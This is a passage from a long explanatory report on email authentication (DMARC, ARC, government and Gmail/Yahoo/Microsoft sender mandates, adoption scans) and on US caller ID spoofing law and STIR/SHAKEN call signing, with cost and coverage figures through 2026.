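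In May 2025, Michael Thomas wrote on a network operators' mailing list that ARC was "basically a failed experimental RFC" that added nothing to DKIM. A receiver that trusts a list can already recognise it by the list's own DKIM signature, but ARC also records whether the original message was authentic, which could help if a forgery gets through an honestly run list. Herr and Levine report that neither ARC nor any similar method was in wide use by May 2026, and list operators accept changed From lines as unavoidable.

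### The 2026 replacement

*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* lists the three documents that replaced the 2015 specification in May 2026. RFC 9989 covers the protocol, RFC 9990 covers summary reports, and RFC 9991 covers reports on single messages. DMARC records look almost the same as before.

The main technical change is in how a receiver works out which organisation a domain belongs to. It must treat news.park.example and park.example as having the same owner, but keep two companies' domains under .co.uk separate. Receivers used to consult a separate list of endings under which people can register names. Now they look for DMARC records one level at a time, starting with the full name and moving towards the ending, with a limit on the number of lookups.

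The new version also drops a setting that let owners apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Owners had meant to use it to tighten their policies gradually, but receivers applied percentages other than 0 and 100 inaccurately. A simple test setting replaces it. Owners can also set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, which stops a forger from escaping the main policy by inventing a subdomain.

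The working group considered removing SPF from DMARC, partly because some domain owners list far more servers than they control. It could not agree, so SPF remains.

### Who paid

SPF, DKIM and DMARC have no licence fees, and their DNS records cost almost nothing. Most of the expense comes from finding every service that sends mail in an organisation's name.

Suppose Alder, the firm from the cheque examples, sends staff email through an office mail service, newsletters through a company hired by its marketing department, invoices through another company, and delivery updates to customers from an old warehouse server. If Alder published "reject" on the first day, receivers might throw away its invoices.

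Alder should therefore begin with the policy "none" and read the reports. The reports show that the invoices fail because the invoicing company uses its own domain in both the return address and the signature. To fix this, the company makes a new pair of keys, keeps the secret one and sends the public one to Alder, which publishes it under a separate selector. The company can then sign invoices as Alder. If Alder later changes supplier, it deletes the public key and the old supplier's signatures stop working.

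The reports also reveal the warehouse server, which the person in charge of email may not know about. Herr and Levine warn that owners commonly overlook such a server or an agreement with an outside sender. They say that organisations that send some kinds of mail only rarely may need many months of reports to be sure nothing is missing. An annual tax notice, for instance, might not appear until the following spring.

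For domains whose users post to lists, Herr and Levine recommend at least a month on "none" and then at least another on "quarantine" before any move to "reject". The reports are formatted for machines, so Alder has to write software to read them or pay a company to do it. The work might take an afternoon for a small firm with one mail service, but it can be a substantial project for a large company with dozens of departments and suppliers.

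The benefit is less certain than the cost. Much of it goes to Alder's customers and their mail providers, who receive fewer forgeries, and Alder may never learn how many frauds it prevented. Alder may therefore be tempted to stay in monitoring mode. Governments and large mailbox providers later began to require more than monitoring.

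## Email mandates, 2017 to 2026

An organisation may lose very little when criminals forge its email. People who believe a false notice from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, can lose money, but they still have to pay HMRC their taxes. *Active cyber defence for the UK* (Civil Service Quarterly, 2018) uses this example to explain why the British government treated forged email as a national problem instead of leaving it to each department. Britain helped its public bodies adopt DMARC, and the US government ordered its agencies to do so. From 2024, the largest mailbox providers set rules for companies as well.

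### Government domains

Criminals often spoofed addresses ending in @HMRC.gov.uk to email British taxpayers about refunds. In November 2016, HMRC's *Combatting phishing* reported that DMARC had already cut phishing emails by 300 million that year. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, then promoted DMARC across the public sector. Its free Mail Check service, described in the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, helped organisations find faults in their email settings.

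An average of 44.1 million messages a month failed the programme's checks in 2017, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC claims big drop in government email scams*. Professional Security reports that an average of 4.5 million malicious emails a month never reached users. If both figures cover the same mail, receivers blocked about a tenth of the failed messages on average, and 38% in June, the peak month for both. Some of the unblocked messages were presumably genuine mail from badly configured servers, and others probably used domains that did not yet have a strict policy.

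Forgers could also invent a government address. In August 2018 criminals tried to send more than 200,000 emails from a non-existent gov.uk address, asking people to pay a fee to receive a refund. Computer Weekly reported that the recipients' mail providers never delivered them. The NCSC had begun work that year on what it called synthetic DMARC, which supplied a policy for gov.uk names that had none of their own. ITPro's *NCSC hails successful proprietary anti-phishing technique* describes it as one of the NCSC's main technical innovations.

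On 16 October 2017, the US Department of Homeland Security issued a binding order, *BOD 18-01* (available from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency). It gave federal agencies 90 days to publish a DMARC record with a policy of at least "none" and an address for reports, and one year to move to "reject". Agencies also had to report their progress every 30 days, and the department scanned their domains to check it. The order did not require agencies to check the mail they received, so it protected the public only where mailbox providers checked incoming mail.

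When the order came out, about 18% of federal domains had a DMARC record and fewer than 10% had a "reject" policy. A year later, 85% had a record and at least 74% had a "reject" policy, according to Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018). The counts come from Agari, which sells email security. eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* reports that Agari had already found 47% adoption by December 2017, which means much of the rise came before the first deadline.

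Up to a quarter of the domains still missed the final deadline, though few voluntary security measures spread as fast as this mandate did. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *DHS must hold agencies accountable for failure to comply*, criticized the agencies that missed it.

The federal order does not bind the states, counties and cities that also use .gov, which may explain why later figures look worse. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found DMARC records on 76.4% of 3,746 .gov domains in February 2026, but only 1,225 domains, or 33% of the total, used "reject".

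Britain's NCSC retired Mail Check on 31 March 2026 and told public bodies to find other ways to monitor DMARC. dmarcian's *NCSC DMARC Changes* links this to a plan to rely more on commercial suppliers, of which dmarcian is one.

### Google and Yahoo's rule

In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail sent to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. In that October 2023 announcement, Google also set stricter rules for bulk senders, starting in February 2024. Yahoo adopted similar rules at the same time.

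Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up all mail from the same main domain. Alder, the firm from the earlier examples, would qualify by sending these accounts 2,500 invoices from alder.example and 2,500 newsletters from news.alder.example in one day. It would remain a bulk sender even if it never sent that many again.

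Yahoo does not publish the volume at which a domain becomes a bulk sender. Its *FAQs* say that forged messages count towards a domain's volume, so a small firm could be classed as a bulk sender because criminals were sending email in its name.

Under Google's *Email sender guidelines*, every sender needs SPF or DKIM, and bulk senders need both, plus a DMARC record. The domain in a bulk sender's From line must match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. The last two rules deal with unwanted mail, whether or not it is spoofed.

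Google does not require the domains to match on forwarded mail or mailing list messages. In 2024 it required these messages to carry ARC headers, the sealed record of earlier checks, but its current FAQ no longer mentions the requirement.

Google increased the penalties gradually. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors on a small percentage of messages that broke the rules, according to a Google statement quoted in ALTA's *Google Cracking Down Against Spammers to Protect Gmail Users* (2024). A mail server normally tries again after a temporary error, so the message usually arrives late. The sender can use the error code to find out what to fix. Google planned to start rejecting some of this mail in April 2024. In November 2025 it stepped up enforcement, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

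Under the current table of penalties in Google's FAQ, a bulk sender without a DMARC record loses only access to help with delivery problems, whereas failing SPF or DKIM can lead to rejection. But the FAQ also lists a temporary error for a missing DMARC record, so Google may delay some of this mail.

For email in general, the first binding rule therefore took effect in February 2024, about twelve years after the industry group made DMARC public.

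### Microsoft's rule

*Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced Microsoft's version on 2 April 2025, and it took effect on 5 May. It covers mail to the company's consumer addresses, such as those at outlook.com and hotmail.com. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, it applies to domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to these addresses.

Microsoft changed the penalty on 29 April, six days before its rules took effect. It had planned to send failing messages to the junk folder, but decided to reject them so that senders and recipients would not wonder why a message was in the junk folder, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Microsoft's policy page still describes the junk folder as the first step.

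Senders had about a month to prepare for Microsoft's rule, compared with four months for Google's.

| | Gmail | Yahoo Mail | Outlook.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies from | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Daily volume of a bulk sender | About 5,000 | Not published | More than 5,000 |
| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both | Both |
| From line must match | SPF or DKIM | SPF or DKIM | SPF or DKIM |
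| Weakest DMARC policy accepted | None | None | None |
| Strongest penalty | Rejection | Rejection | Rejection |

The rules can also stop genuine mail. In a comment under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), a business complained that Microsoft was blocking its messages even though they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested that the domains might not match, but a mismatch would have made DMARC fail, so if the business had read its results correctly, something else caused the blocking.

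### Fewer unauthenticated messages

In October 2024 Neil Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, gave Google's first results to the journalist Davey Winder for a Forbes article. mundo1phone's *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024) reprints it. Kumaran said Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders had sent 265 billion fewer in 2024. The year was not over, so the second figure must be a partial count or a projection.

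If the two figures cover the same period, unauthenticated mail fell from about 408 billion messages to 143 billion. If the 65% fall also started where the earlier 75% fall ended, Google had removed about 91% of unauthenticated mail in total.

Fraud probably fell by much less than unauthenticated mail did. The unauthenticated total drops when a shop sets up DKIM for its newsletters or a spammer starts signing mail from his own domain, but neither change prevents any crime. Gmail was also already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day in 2023. At that rate, it would block 265 billion in about 18 days.

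Still, the rule changed what senders did. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, reports in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* that 2.5 million domains added email authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. It also noticed that most marketers chose the policy "none" and did not ask for reports.

### How many domains enforce

Three scans from 2026 show how common this still is. EasyDMARC (2026) examined 1.8 million leading domains. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) used data from 18 July on the top million domains in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. DMARCguard scanned all 5.5 million domains on the Tranco list in February.

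| | Domains scanned | With a DMARC record | Records that enforce | All domains that enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berezin | 1 million | 46% | 46.9% | 22% |
| EasyDMARC | 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% | 23% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

Berezin found that 46.9% of domains with a DMARC record enforced it, while EasyDMARC's 23% is a share of all the domains it scanned, of which 411,935 enforced DMARC. The two scans nearly agree when both shares are calculated on the same basis. Berezin also used a stricter test, counting a policy only if it applied to all failing messages.

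DMARCguard's figures are lower mainly because its longer list includes less popular sites. Among the 10,000 most popular domains, it found DMARC records on 62.5%.

These scans count domains rather than messages, so a bank that sends millions of messages has the same weight as a club that sends ten. The share of real mail with DMARC protection could therefore be much higher than the share of domains.

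Berezin concluded that the 2024 rules had failed to move domain owners from publishing a record to enforcing it, citing a fall of 0.44 percentage points in the enforcing share over 30 days. Thirty days is a short period, and the share can fall even while more domains enforce, if the number of records set to "none" grows faster. EasyDMARC reports that the number of enforcing domains is rising. Among the 500 largest US companies by revenue, more than 80% enforced by early 2026, up from 62.7% in EasyDMARC's 2025 figures. But more than half of the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, were still only monitoring.

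### Why many owners stop at "none"

All three mailbox providers accept "none". Google's guidelines say so directly, Microsoft recommends "reject" but does not require it, and Dupont (2026), in *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, gives the same minimum for Yahoo. A sender can meet this part of the rules by copying one line:

```
v=DMARC1; p=none;
```

Berezin found exactly this record on 58,064 domains, and the same record without the last semicolon on another 32,682. Together they make up a fifth of all the DMARC records he found. These owners have asked receivers to take no action, and they are not monitoring either, because the record contains no address for reports.

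Berezin's statement that such a record "protects nobody" is slightly too strong, because Google treats a DMARC failure as one reason among several to reject a message or put it in the spam folder. But the domain owner has left the decision to each receiver's filter.

A stricter policy can also make the owner lose genuine mail, as with Carol's post to the mailing list, and CISA warned agencies to plan for this. DMARCguard found records on 84% of .edu domains, which US colleges use, but only 18% had a "reject" policy. It attributes the gap to graduates who forward their mail.

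Sean Kamath, a small operator who runs two mail servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that Gmail already often marked his messages as spam. He feared that "quarantine" would make this worse, and said he had no time to process the reports. Berezin replied that the change was safer than it felt for mail whose domains matched, which was probably true. But Kamath would gain little from the change, and any lost messages would affect his family.

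The US order and the mailbox providers' rules had different results largely because they set different minimums. Federal agencies had to adopt a "reject" policy, and about three quarters of their domains did so within a year. Bulk senders only had to publish a record, and many did no more than that. Agencies also answered to one government, so a mailbox provider that demanded "reject" from every company would probably see slower progress and many more lost messages.

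### Fraud that passes the checks

Business email compromise is the FBI's term for frauds in which criminals use email to trick organisations into sending them money. DMARCguard cites FBI figures for 2024, the year Google and Yahoo began enforcing their rules, which show losses of $2.77 billion across 21,442 complaints, or about $129,000 each. With losses that large, a criminal needs only one message to succeed, so he can send far fewer than the 5,000 that would make him a bulk sender.

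Suppose Birch supplies Alder, and a thief wants Alder to pay Birch's next invoice into his own bank account. If he sends an email as billing@birch.example from his own server and Birch has a "reject" policy, Alder's mail provider will probably refuse the message.

He can instead write from a lookalike domain of his own, such as birch-billing.example, which Birch's policy does not cover.

He can also steal the password of someone in Birch's accounts department. His message then leaves through Birch's own server with Birch's valid signature, so even the strictest policy Birch could set would not block it. He can reply within a real conversation about a real invoice. Alder could catch both frauds by ringing Birch on a number it already had before changing the bank details.

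The FBI total shows that business email fraud remained very costly after the new rules began. The total does not separate losses by method, so we cannot use it to estimate how much a "reject" policy on every domain would have saved.

Small Wars Journal's *A Maginot Line in Cyberspace* similarly objected to the US order, arguing that DMARC does not solve phishing and that attackers routinely get past it. Both points are true, but the order had the narrower aim of making government addresses hard to forge.

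British evidence suggests that some criminals moved to lookalike domains. Fewer messages used forged gov.uk addresses as 2017 went on, while the NCSC saw criminals register more deceptive names. Silicon UK's *NCSC Programme Blocks 30 Million Phishing Emails In One Month* lists onlinehmrc-gov.uk and refunds-dvla.co.uk among those the NCSC had taken down. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, expected the programme's success to make attackers change their methods.

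This displacement still leaves the public somewhat better off. A careful reader may notice a lookalike address, and the authorities can have the domain shut down. Sites imitating British government brands stayed online for 42 hours before the programme and ten hours by the end of its first year. Neither safeguard works against a hijacked account, because its address is genuine and its owner needs to keep using it.

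## Caller ID rules and call signing, to 2021

When Google and Yahoo began enforcing their rules, email senders could already use SPF, DKIM and DMARC to comply. US telephone companies first had to develop a comparable method for caller ID, the call-signing system STIR/SHAKEN. Congress tried simply banning deceptive spoofing in 2010, then made STIR/SHAKEN compulsory in 2019.

### Free software and false numbers

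US phone companies introduced caller ID in 1987, according to Wang and colleagues, and internet calling later made it cheap to falsify. According to *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, spoofing once relied on physical routers that could be too expensive for scammers. By 2019 they could download free software that did the same job on an ordinary computer, and set it to show one false number or a constantly changing series. With an autodialler, which dials a list of numbers automatically, they could place millions of calls from anywhere in the world.

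Peterson and colleagues distinguish two reasons for spoofing caller ID. An impersonator needs a particular number, such as a bank's. He may also want the number of someone whose voicemail he wants to hear, because some systems play messages without a password to anyone who appears to be calling from the owner's phone. A robocaller, who sends out recorded messages, may not care which number appears as long as it isn't his own. He changes it often to make his calls harder to block or trace.

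Robocalls could also do harm by volume alone. Tufts Medical Center in Boston received more than 4,500 in two hours, and an hour-long surge disabled the phone lines of several emergency call centres in Tarrant County, Texas. Both cases appear in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor; Implementation of TRACED Act* (2020), the order that later made call signing compulsory.

### The 2010 ban

In December 2010 the U.S. Congress passed the *Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009*. It banned people in the United States from spoofing caller ID to cheat or harm someone. The FCC could fine an offender up to $10,000 for each violation, or up to $1 million for a continuing one, but it had to begin a case within two years of the violation.

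Peterson and colleagues thought a ban could not be enough, because people who spoof numbers are usually committing other crimes already. Many were outside the United States, where the original law did not reach them. Investigators had trouble finding even those inside the country, because the displayed number was false. They had to identify the call by the number called and the time, then ask each phone company on the route where it had received the call from.

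GAO counted 62 spoofing cases that three federal agencies brought between April 2006 and June 2019, fewer than five a year. By one estimate, Americans received 58 billion unwanted calls in 2019.

Telecompetitor's *FCC Proposes Further Action Against Spoofing, Highlights Robocall Enforcement Actions* puts the fines the FCC had proposed or imposed since 2010 under the spoofing and telemarketing laws at $245.9 million. But Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million. It's collected $6,790* reports that the government had collected only about 0.003% of telemarketing fines since 2015, based on government records reviewed by The Wall Street Journal. Those records don't cover fines under the spoofing law, but spoofers are probably no easier to collect from.

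Congress later extended the spoofing ban to calls from abroad and doubled the time limit for penalizing violations to four years. Neither change helped the person answering the phone tell whether a number was false.

### From STIR to a federal deadline

The IETF, which had already standardised the main email methods, took up the problem in 2013. *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited BoF Results in Motivated Working Group* (Johnston, 2013) describes a preparatory meeting that attracted both telephone and email engineers, after more than 500 messages on its mailing list in a month. The resulting working group was named STIR, from the first four words of that title. "Revisited" refers to earlier attempts, including SIP Identity, that had failed.

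In 2016 the FCC brought phone companies together in the Robocall Strike Force. The group, led by the head of AT&T, pressed for faster work on the standards. Two industry bodies, the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS) and the SIP Forum, then wrote SHAKEN, which sets out how phone companies should apply STIR so that their systems work together. They published the first version in early 2017, and the IETF published the main STIR specifications in 2018.

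The companies still needed someone to decide who could have a certificate. In May 2018 an FCC advisory council recommended an authority run by a board from across the industry, and suggested that companies able to sign calls start within about a year. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, accepted the plan and in November asked the large companies to be ready by the end of 2019. They could not get certificates from an approved issuer until December 2019. In the meantime, one company, Bandwidth, exchanged some calls with Verizon using certificates it had signed itself.

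By the end of 2019, seven large companies had upgraded their networks, but they exchanged few signed calls with one another. Comcast authenticated nearly all calls between its own residential customers, but it verified signatures on only 14.25% of the calls those customers received from other companies. Verizon was signing under half of its calls to one company and under 5% of its calls to three others. It told the FCC that this was "a classic collectivity challenge" that the industry might not overcome on its own. Pai's request had persuaded companies to install the equipment, but most of the benefit depended on what other companies did, which is close to Ozment and Schechter's model.

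The U.S. Congress' *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019), known as the TRACED Act, became law on 30 December 2019 and gave the FCC 18 months to require call signing on internet-based networks. The FCC adopted its order on 31 March 2020 and set the deadline for 30 June 2021.

ACA Connects, a trade body for smaller cable companies, wanted the rule to cover only phone companies that originated large volumes of illegal robocalls. The FCC objected that robocallers could move to another company. Congress had also offered an exemption to companies that were already well advanced in adopting call signing, and seven qualified in December 2020, according to the FCC (2021). But they had to be capable of finishing by the same deadline, so the exemption probably had little effect on how soon they signed calls.

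Other companies received more time:

| Who has to sign | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Most companies whose customers make calls | 30 June 2021 |
| Small companies without their own network facilities | 30 June 2022 |
| Small companies with their own network facilities | 30 June 2023 |
| Gateway carriers, which bring foreign calls into the United States | 30 June 2023 |
| Other intermediate carriers, if they are the first to receive an unsigned call from the company where it started | 31 December 2023 |
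| Any company, for the parts of its network that do not use internet technology | None yet |

Small companies, meaning those with 100,000 lines or fewer, originally had until 2023 to implement STIR/SHAKEN, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025). The FCC shortened the extension by a year for those without their own facilities because it thought they were likely sources of illegal robocalls. Wang and colleagues give June 2022 as the deadline for companies other than gateway carriers, but the general deadline was June 2021.

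### One call, from signature to check

Suppose Park Bank's fraud department rings Alder about a suspicious cheque. Park buys phone service from a company called Fern, and Alder buys it from Moss.

Park's equipment sends Fern a set-up message with the number Park wants to show and the number it is calling. Fern then chooses an attestation level based on how far it can vouch for the call. Fern assigned the displayed number to Park, so it chooses level A. If another company had assigned the number and Fern had not verified Park's right to use it, Fern would choose B. A gateway carrier that receives a call from abroad and knows nothing about the caller would choose C.

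Next, Fern's software writes a short token. Decoded, it looks like this:

```
{ "attest": "A",
  "orig": {"tn": "12025550100"},
  "dest": {"tn": ["12025550147"]},
  "iat": 1625054400,
  "origid": "..." }
```

Park's number follows "orig" and Alder's follows "dest". The figure after "iat" is the time of signing in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon GMT on 30 June 2021. "Origid" is a code that helps Fern trace where the call entered its network. Fern signs the token with its secret key, then adds the token and the web address of Fern's certificate to the set-up message.

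When the call arrives, Moss fetches the certificate and confirms that an approved body issued it. It uses the certificate's public key to check the signature, then compares the numbers in the token with those in the set-up message. Because the token includes Alder's number and the time, a thief who copies it cannot use it to call someone else, or to call Alder next week.

The token is signed but not encrypted, although the FCC describes it as encrypted. Every company that carries the call can therefore read the numbers and the attestation level. Park and Alder lose little privacy from this, since those companies already see both numbers.

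Moss decides what to do with the result. It can show Alder a mark showing that the number is verified, or feed the result into software that looks for suspicious calls. The FCC's 2020 order did not require phone companies to display anything.

Park Bank could sign its own email with DKIM, but Fern signs phone calls on Park's behalf, so neither Park nor Alder needs new equipment. The rollout therefore involved about 2,600 phone companies instead of the owners of some 455 million phone connections. However, Moss has to rely on Fern's assurance that Park may use the number.

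### When the phone company does not know

Fern may lack the information to choose the right level. Many businesses get their numbers from one company and place calls through another, which cannot easily confirm that they have the right to use those numbers. Their genuine calls may then receive only a B. The IETF proposed letting the company that controls a number give its customer a credential for signing calls through any carrier.

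Some companies wanted the FCC to postpone the mandate until the industry had solved such cases. The FCC refused because a delay would have rewarded anyone who stalled work on the standards. The refusal seems reasonable, since ordinary household and mobile calls did not depend on solving those cases.

Resellers cause a different problem. If Fern sells phone service wholesale, its customer may be a reseller, and the caller may be the reseller's customer. The ATIS standards allow Fern to attest to what it knows about the reseller, so an A-level attestation can be correct even when Fern does not know who the caller is. The trade bodies USTelecom and CTIA asked the FCC to define the customer as whoever makes the call. The FCC declined in 2024, saying that this would depart from the standards and could disrupt arrangements they allowed.

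### Calls that lose their tokens

The set-up message of an internet call is text, so a phone company can easily add the token as an extra line. Older networks use a different signalling system that has no place for it. Wang and colleagues put the signatures and certificates at several kilobytes.

Suppose Fern and Moss both use internet equipment, but a third company carries the call between them over an older network. A machine at the entrance to that network translates the set-up message into the old format, which has room for Park's number but not for the token. At the exit, another machine writes a new internet message from what is left. Moss receives Park's number without the token, so it cannot tell whether Fern signed the call.

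*Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that one company on the route that does not support the system is enough to cause this. TDS, which often connected to other carriers using the old technology, told the FCC that when it began signing, only a small percentage of its calls would travel between companies in internet form.

One remedy is to send the token separately over the internet. Fern leaves it on a server, and Moss collects it when the call arrives. This work was still at an early stage in 2020, and Wang and colleagues doubt that phone companies could find a server operator they all trust.

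The TRACED Act postponed the duty to sign calls on older networks until a suitable method was reasonably available. Until then, the owners of these networks had to run programmes to stop illegal robocalls from starting on them. The FCC could end the postponement for a company that made no reasonable effort to help develop a method. But without a fixed date, owners of old equipment had little reason to hurry, even though their equipment also removed other companies' signatures.

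### Who may sign

The industry runs the certificate system itself. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which operates under ATIS, sets the rules. STI-GA chose the company iconectiv as Policy Administrator. Iconectiv checks phone companies that want to take part and approves the certification authorities that issue certificates.

To qualify, Fern must file a revenue form with the FCC and have an industry company code. It must normally also be listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies explain what they do about illegal calls. Iconectiv then gives Fern a Service Provider Code token, a permit unrelated to the tokens on calls. Fern presents this permit to a certification authority to get a certificate. Until May 2021, companies also needed direct access to telephone numbers from the national administrators, which excluded many that got their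 numbers from other carriers. STI-GA dropped this condition shortly before the June deadline.

Under STI-GA's rules, a company that loses its permit cannot renew its certificate. In 2025, Iconectiv revoked 99 permits for unpaid fees and later restored 40. It revoked another 99 because companies had not supplied the revenue data used to set the fees, and later restored 20. Seven other companies lost their permits after the FCC removed those companies from its database. STI-GA also accepts complaints about improper attestation, but reported no revocations for that reason in its account of 2025.

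A company may pay a specialist to run the signing software, but since September 2025 it has had to choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate. Before that, some companies had their calls signed with another company's certificate, and TransNexus argued that this let bad actors hide illegal calls among legitimate ones. More than 550 companies joined the system in 2025, most of them between June and September, bringing the total above 1,900.

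Wang and colleagues criticise the industry's control of the system. Some companies that helped design it later became certification authorities and now earn fees from companies legally required to take part. STI-GA replies that an industry body can respond quickly to change. Phone companies can choose among 11 authorities, so they can avoid one that charges too much, but competition cannot correct a rule that suits all 11.

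### Who paid

The FCC left each phone company to pay its own call-signing costs. The TRACED Act has a clause headed "No additional cost to consumers or small business customers", but it bars only a separate charge on their bills. The FCC added this ban to its rules in 2020. Phone companies could still recover the money by raising their ordinary prices, and the ban does not protect large business customers.

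Part of the cost is an annual fee for running the governance system. STI-GA calculates it from what phone companies report on the FCC's Form 499-A. Wang and colleagues describe fees in the system as normally based on annual revenue, but the form contains several revenue figures, and STI-GA does not specify in its annual report which one it uses. The 2026 fee is $27.05 for every million dollars of revenue, with a minimum of $450 and a maximum of $97,500.

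| Revenue used for the fee | Revenue × 0.00002705 | Fee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $27.05 | $450 |
| $100 million | $2,705 | $2,705 |
| $1 billion | $27,050 | $27,050 |
| $10 billion | $270,500 | $97,500 |

The minimum fee applies to companies with revenue below about $16.6 million, and the maximum to those above about $3.6 billion. As a share of revenue, the smallest companies therefore pay the most and the very largest pay the least. Both the minimum and maximum fees have fallen by about half or more since 2020, when they were $825 and $240,000. One likely reason is that more companies now share the cost.

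For most companies the fee is small compared with the cost of signing and checking calls. In 2020 the FCC used estimates of $15,000 to $300,000 a year for each company's running costs, including certificates. For 2,600 companies, that comes to $39 million to $780 million a year. The largest companies also faced set-up costs in the tens of millions of dollars.

The FCC put the benefits much higher. It valued the nuisance of each illegal scam call at 10 cents and assumed 30 billion such calls a year, or $3 billion. For fraud, it relied on a survey by Truecaller, a caller ID company, in which 17% of respondents had lost money to a phone scam in the past year. Truecaller applied this share to 253 million adults, which gave about 43 million victims, and multiplied by an average loss of $244 to reach $10.5 billion.

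These sums estimate what Americans would gain if all such calls and fraud stopped. The FCC acknowledged that signing could not achieve this alone, and it did not estimate how much signing would prevent. If the two benefits together are worth $13.5 billion, signing would need to prevent only about 6% of the harm to cover even the highest running costs. But the FCC had no direct evidence that signing would prevent that much, because few companies were yet exchanging signed calls.

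The case was weaker for small companies. Smithville Telephone Company calculated that the $3 billion benefit came to 55 cents per line per month and questioned whether this justified the rule. A rural company with 319 customers estimated that running costs of $100,000 a year would come to $26 per line, which must be a monthly figure. The FCC answered that the benefits to all Americans far exceeded the costs and proposed to give small companies more time.

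### Canada, France and Britain

Canada followed the United States in April 2021, when its regulator, the CRTC, ordered phone companies to use STIR/SHAKEN on internet-based calls, with permits from a separate Canadian authority. The CRTC's *Reduction of reporting requirements for STIR/SHAKEN* (2025) ended half-yearly progress reports for most companies because, on average, they were authenticating the vast majority of these calls. Some other companies were only starting, as they replaced their older networks.

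A Canadian phone company can check an American signature only if it can recognise American certificates. In 2025, STI-GA was preparing to automate that recognition for US calls delivered in Canada and other countries. It also arranged for an outside agency to investigate any foreign authority that wants to connect its system to the American one.

France passed a law in July 2020 that requires phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers and cut off calls that fail. The companies use a system based on STIR/SHAKEN and began cutting off unauthenticated calls in October 2024, with some exceptions. The American mandate of 2021, by contrast, required companies to sign and check calls but not to block unsigned ones.

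Ofcom, Britain's telecoms regulator, announced in February 2024 that it would not go ahead with call signing for the time being, citing the time and cost involved and doubts about how well it would work. Many British lines still used the older technology that drops tokens. BT had planned to retire its old network by 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, but later postponed this to January 2027.

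Ofcom concentrated instead on having phone companies block calls that arrive from abroad with a British number. This needs no certificates, and it works fairly well for landline numbers, which legitimate calls from abroad seldom show. Mobile numbers are harder, because the caller may be a British customer on holiday. Blocking at the border also doesn't stop false numbers on calls that start in Britain.

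## Results of call signing, 2021 to 2026

Five years after the main deadline for call signing, just over half of the calls in TransNexus' data arrived signed, and Americans were still getting billions of robocalls a month. Old equipment removes many signatures, and some phone companies give robocalls A-level attestations. But signed calls are easier to trace, and a call with an A-level attestation is much less likely to be a robocall than one with a C-level attestation.

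### How many calls arrive signed

The figures below cover calls that reached TransNexus' customers. They come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and its monthly reports for October to December 2025 and July and August 2026. The FCC cites the figure for October 2024.

| Month | Calls that arrive signed | Calls that arrive with an A |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% | – |
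| September 2025 | 38.0% | 25.7% |
| October 2025 | 38.8% | 25.2% |
| November 2025 | 43.5% | – |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | – |
| June 2026 | 48.8% | 30.8% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 33.7% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% |

Coverage fell by 11 percentage points in the year to September 2025, then rose by almost 17 points to a record in August 2026. Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because TransNexus had data from "well over a hundred" phone companies in October 2025 and "hundreds" by the following summer. The 5.5-point jump in July could also come from a single large carrier changing its routes.

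The August total may overstate how many signatures were usable. Calls with an A, B or C attestation make up only 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain the other 7.3 percentage points. If those signatures were faulty, slightly less than half of calls still had usable ones.

TNS sees more of the network, with 1.9 billion call events a day from more than 150 phone companies that serve nearly 300 million subscribers. TNS (2026) found that about 85% of traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in the first half of 2026, about the same share as TNS (2024) reported for 2023. The share for smaller companies was about 20%, up from 17.5% in 2025. TransNexus' figure falls between these two groups' shares because its customers receive calls from companies of every size.

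The FCC must report to Congress every three years on how well call signing works. In its 2022 report, the FCC judged signing effective at authenticating caller ID but warned that some companies might be applying the standards incorrectly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. In the second report, which STI-GA's *Federal Legislation* dates to December 2025, the FCC acknowledged that improper attestation was a problem. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarizes what companies and consumer groups told the FCC. Eight filers complained about old lines and five about improper A-level attestations.

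### Signatures lost on old lines

Coverage stayed at about 38% from July to October 2025, even as hundreds of companies joined the signing system. It then rose by almost six percentage points in November and December, while the number of companies signing calls fell slightly. The number of participating companies therefore seems to matter less than the routes calls take and what the largest carriers do.

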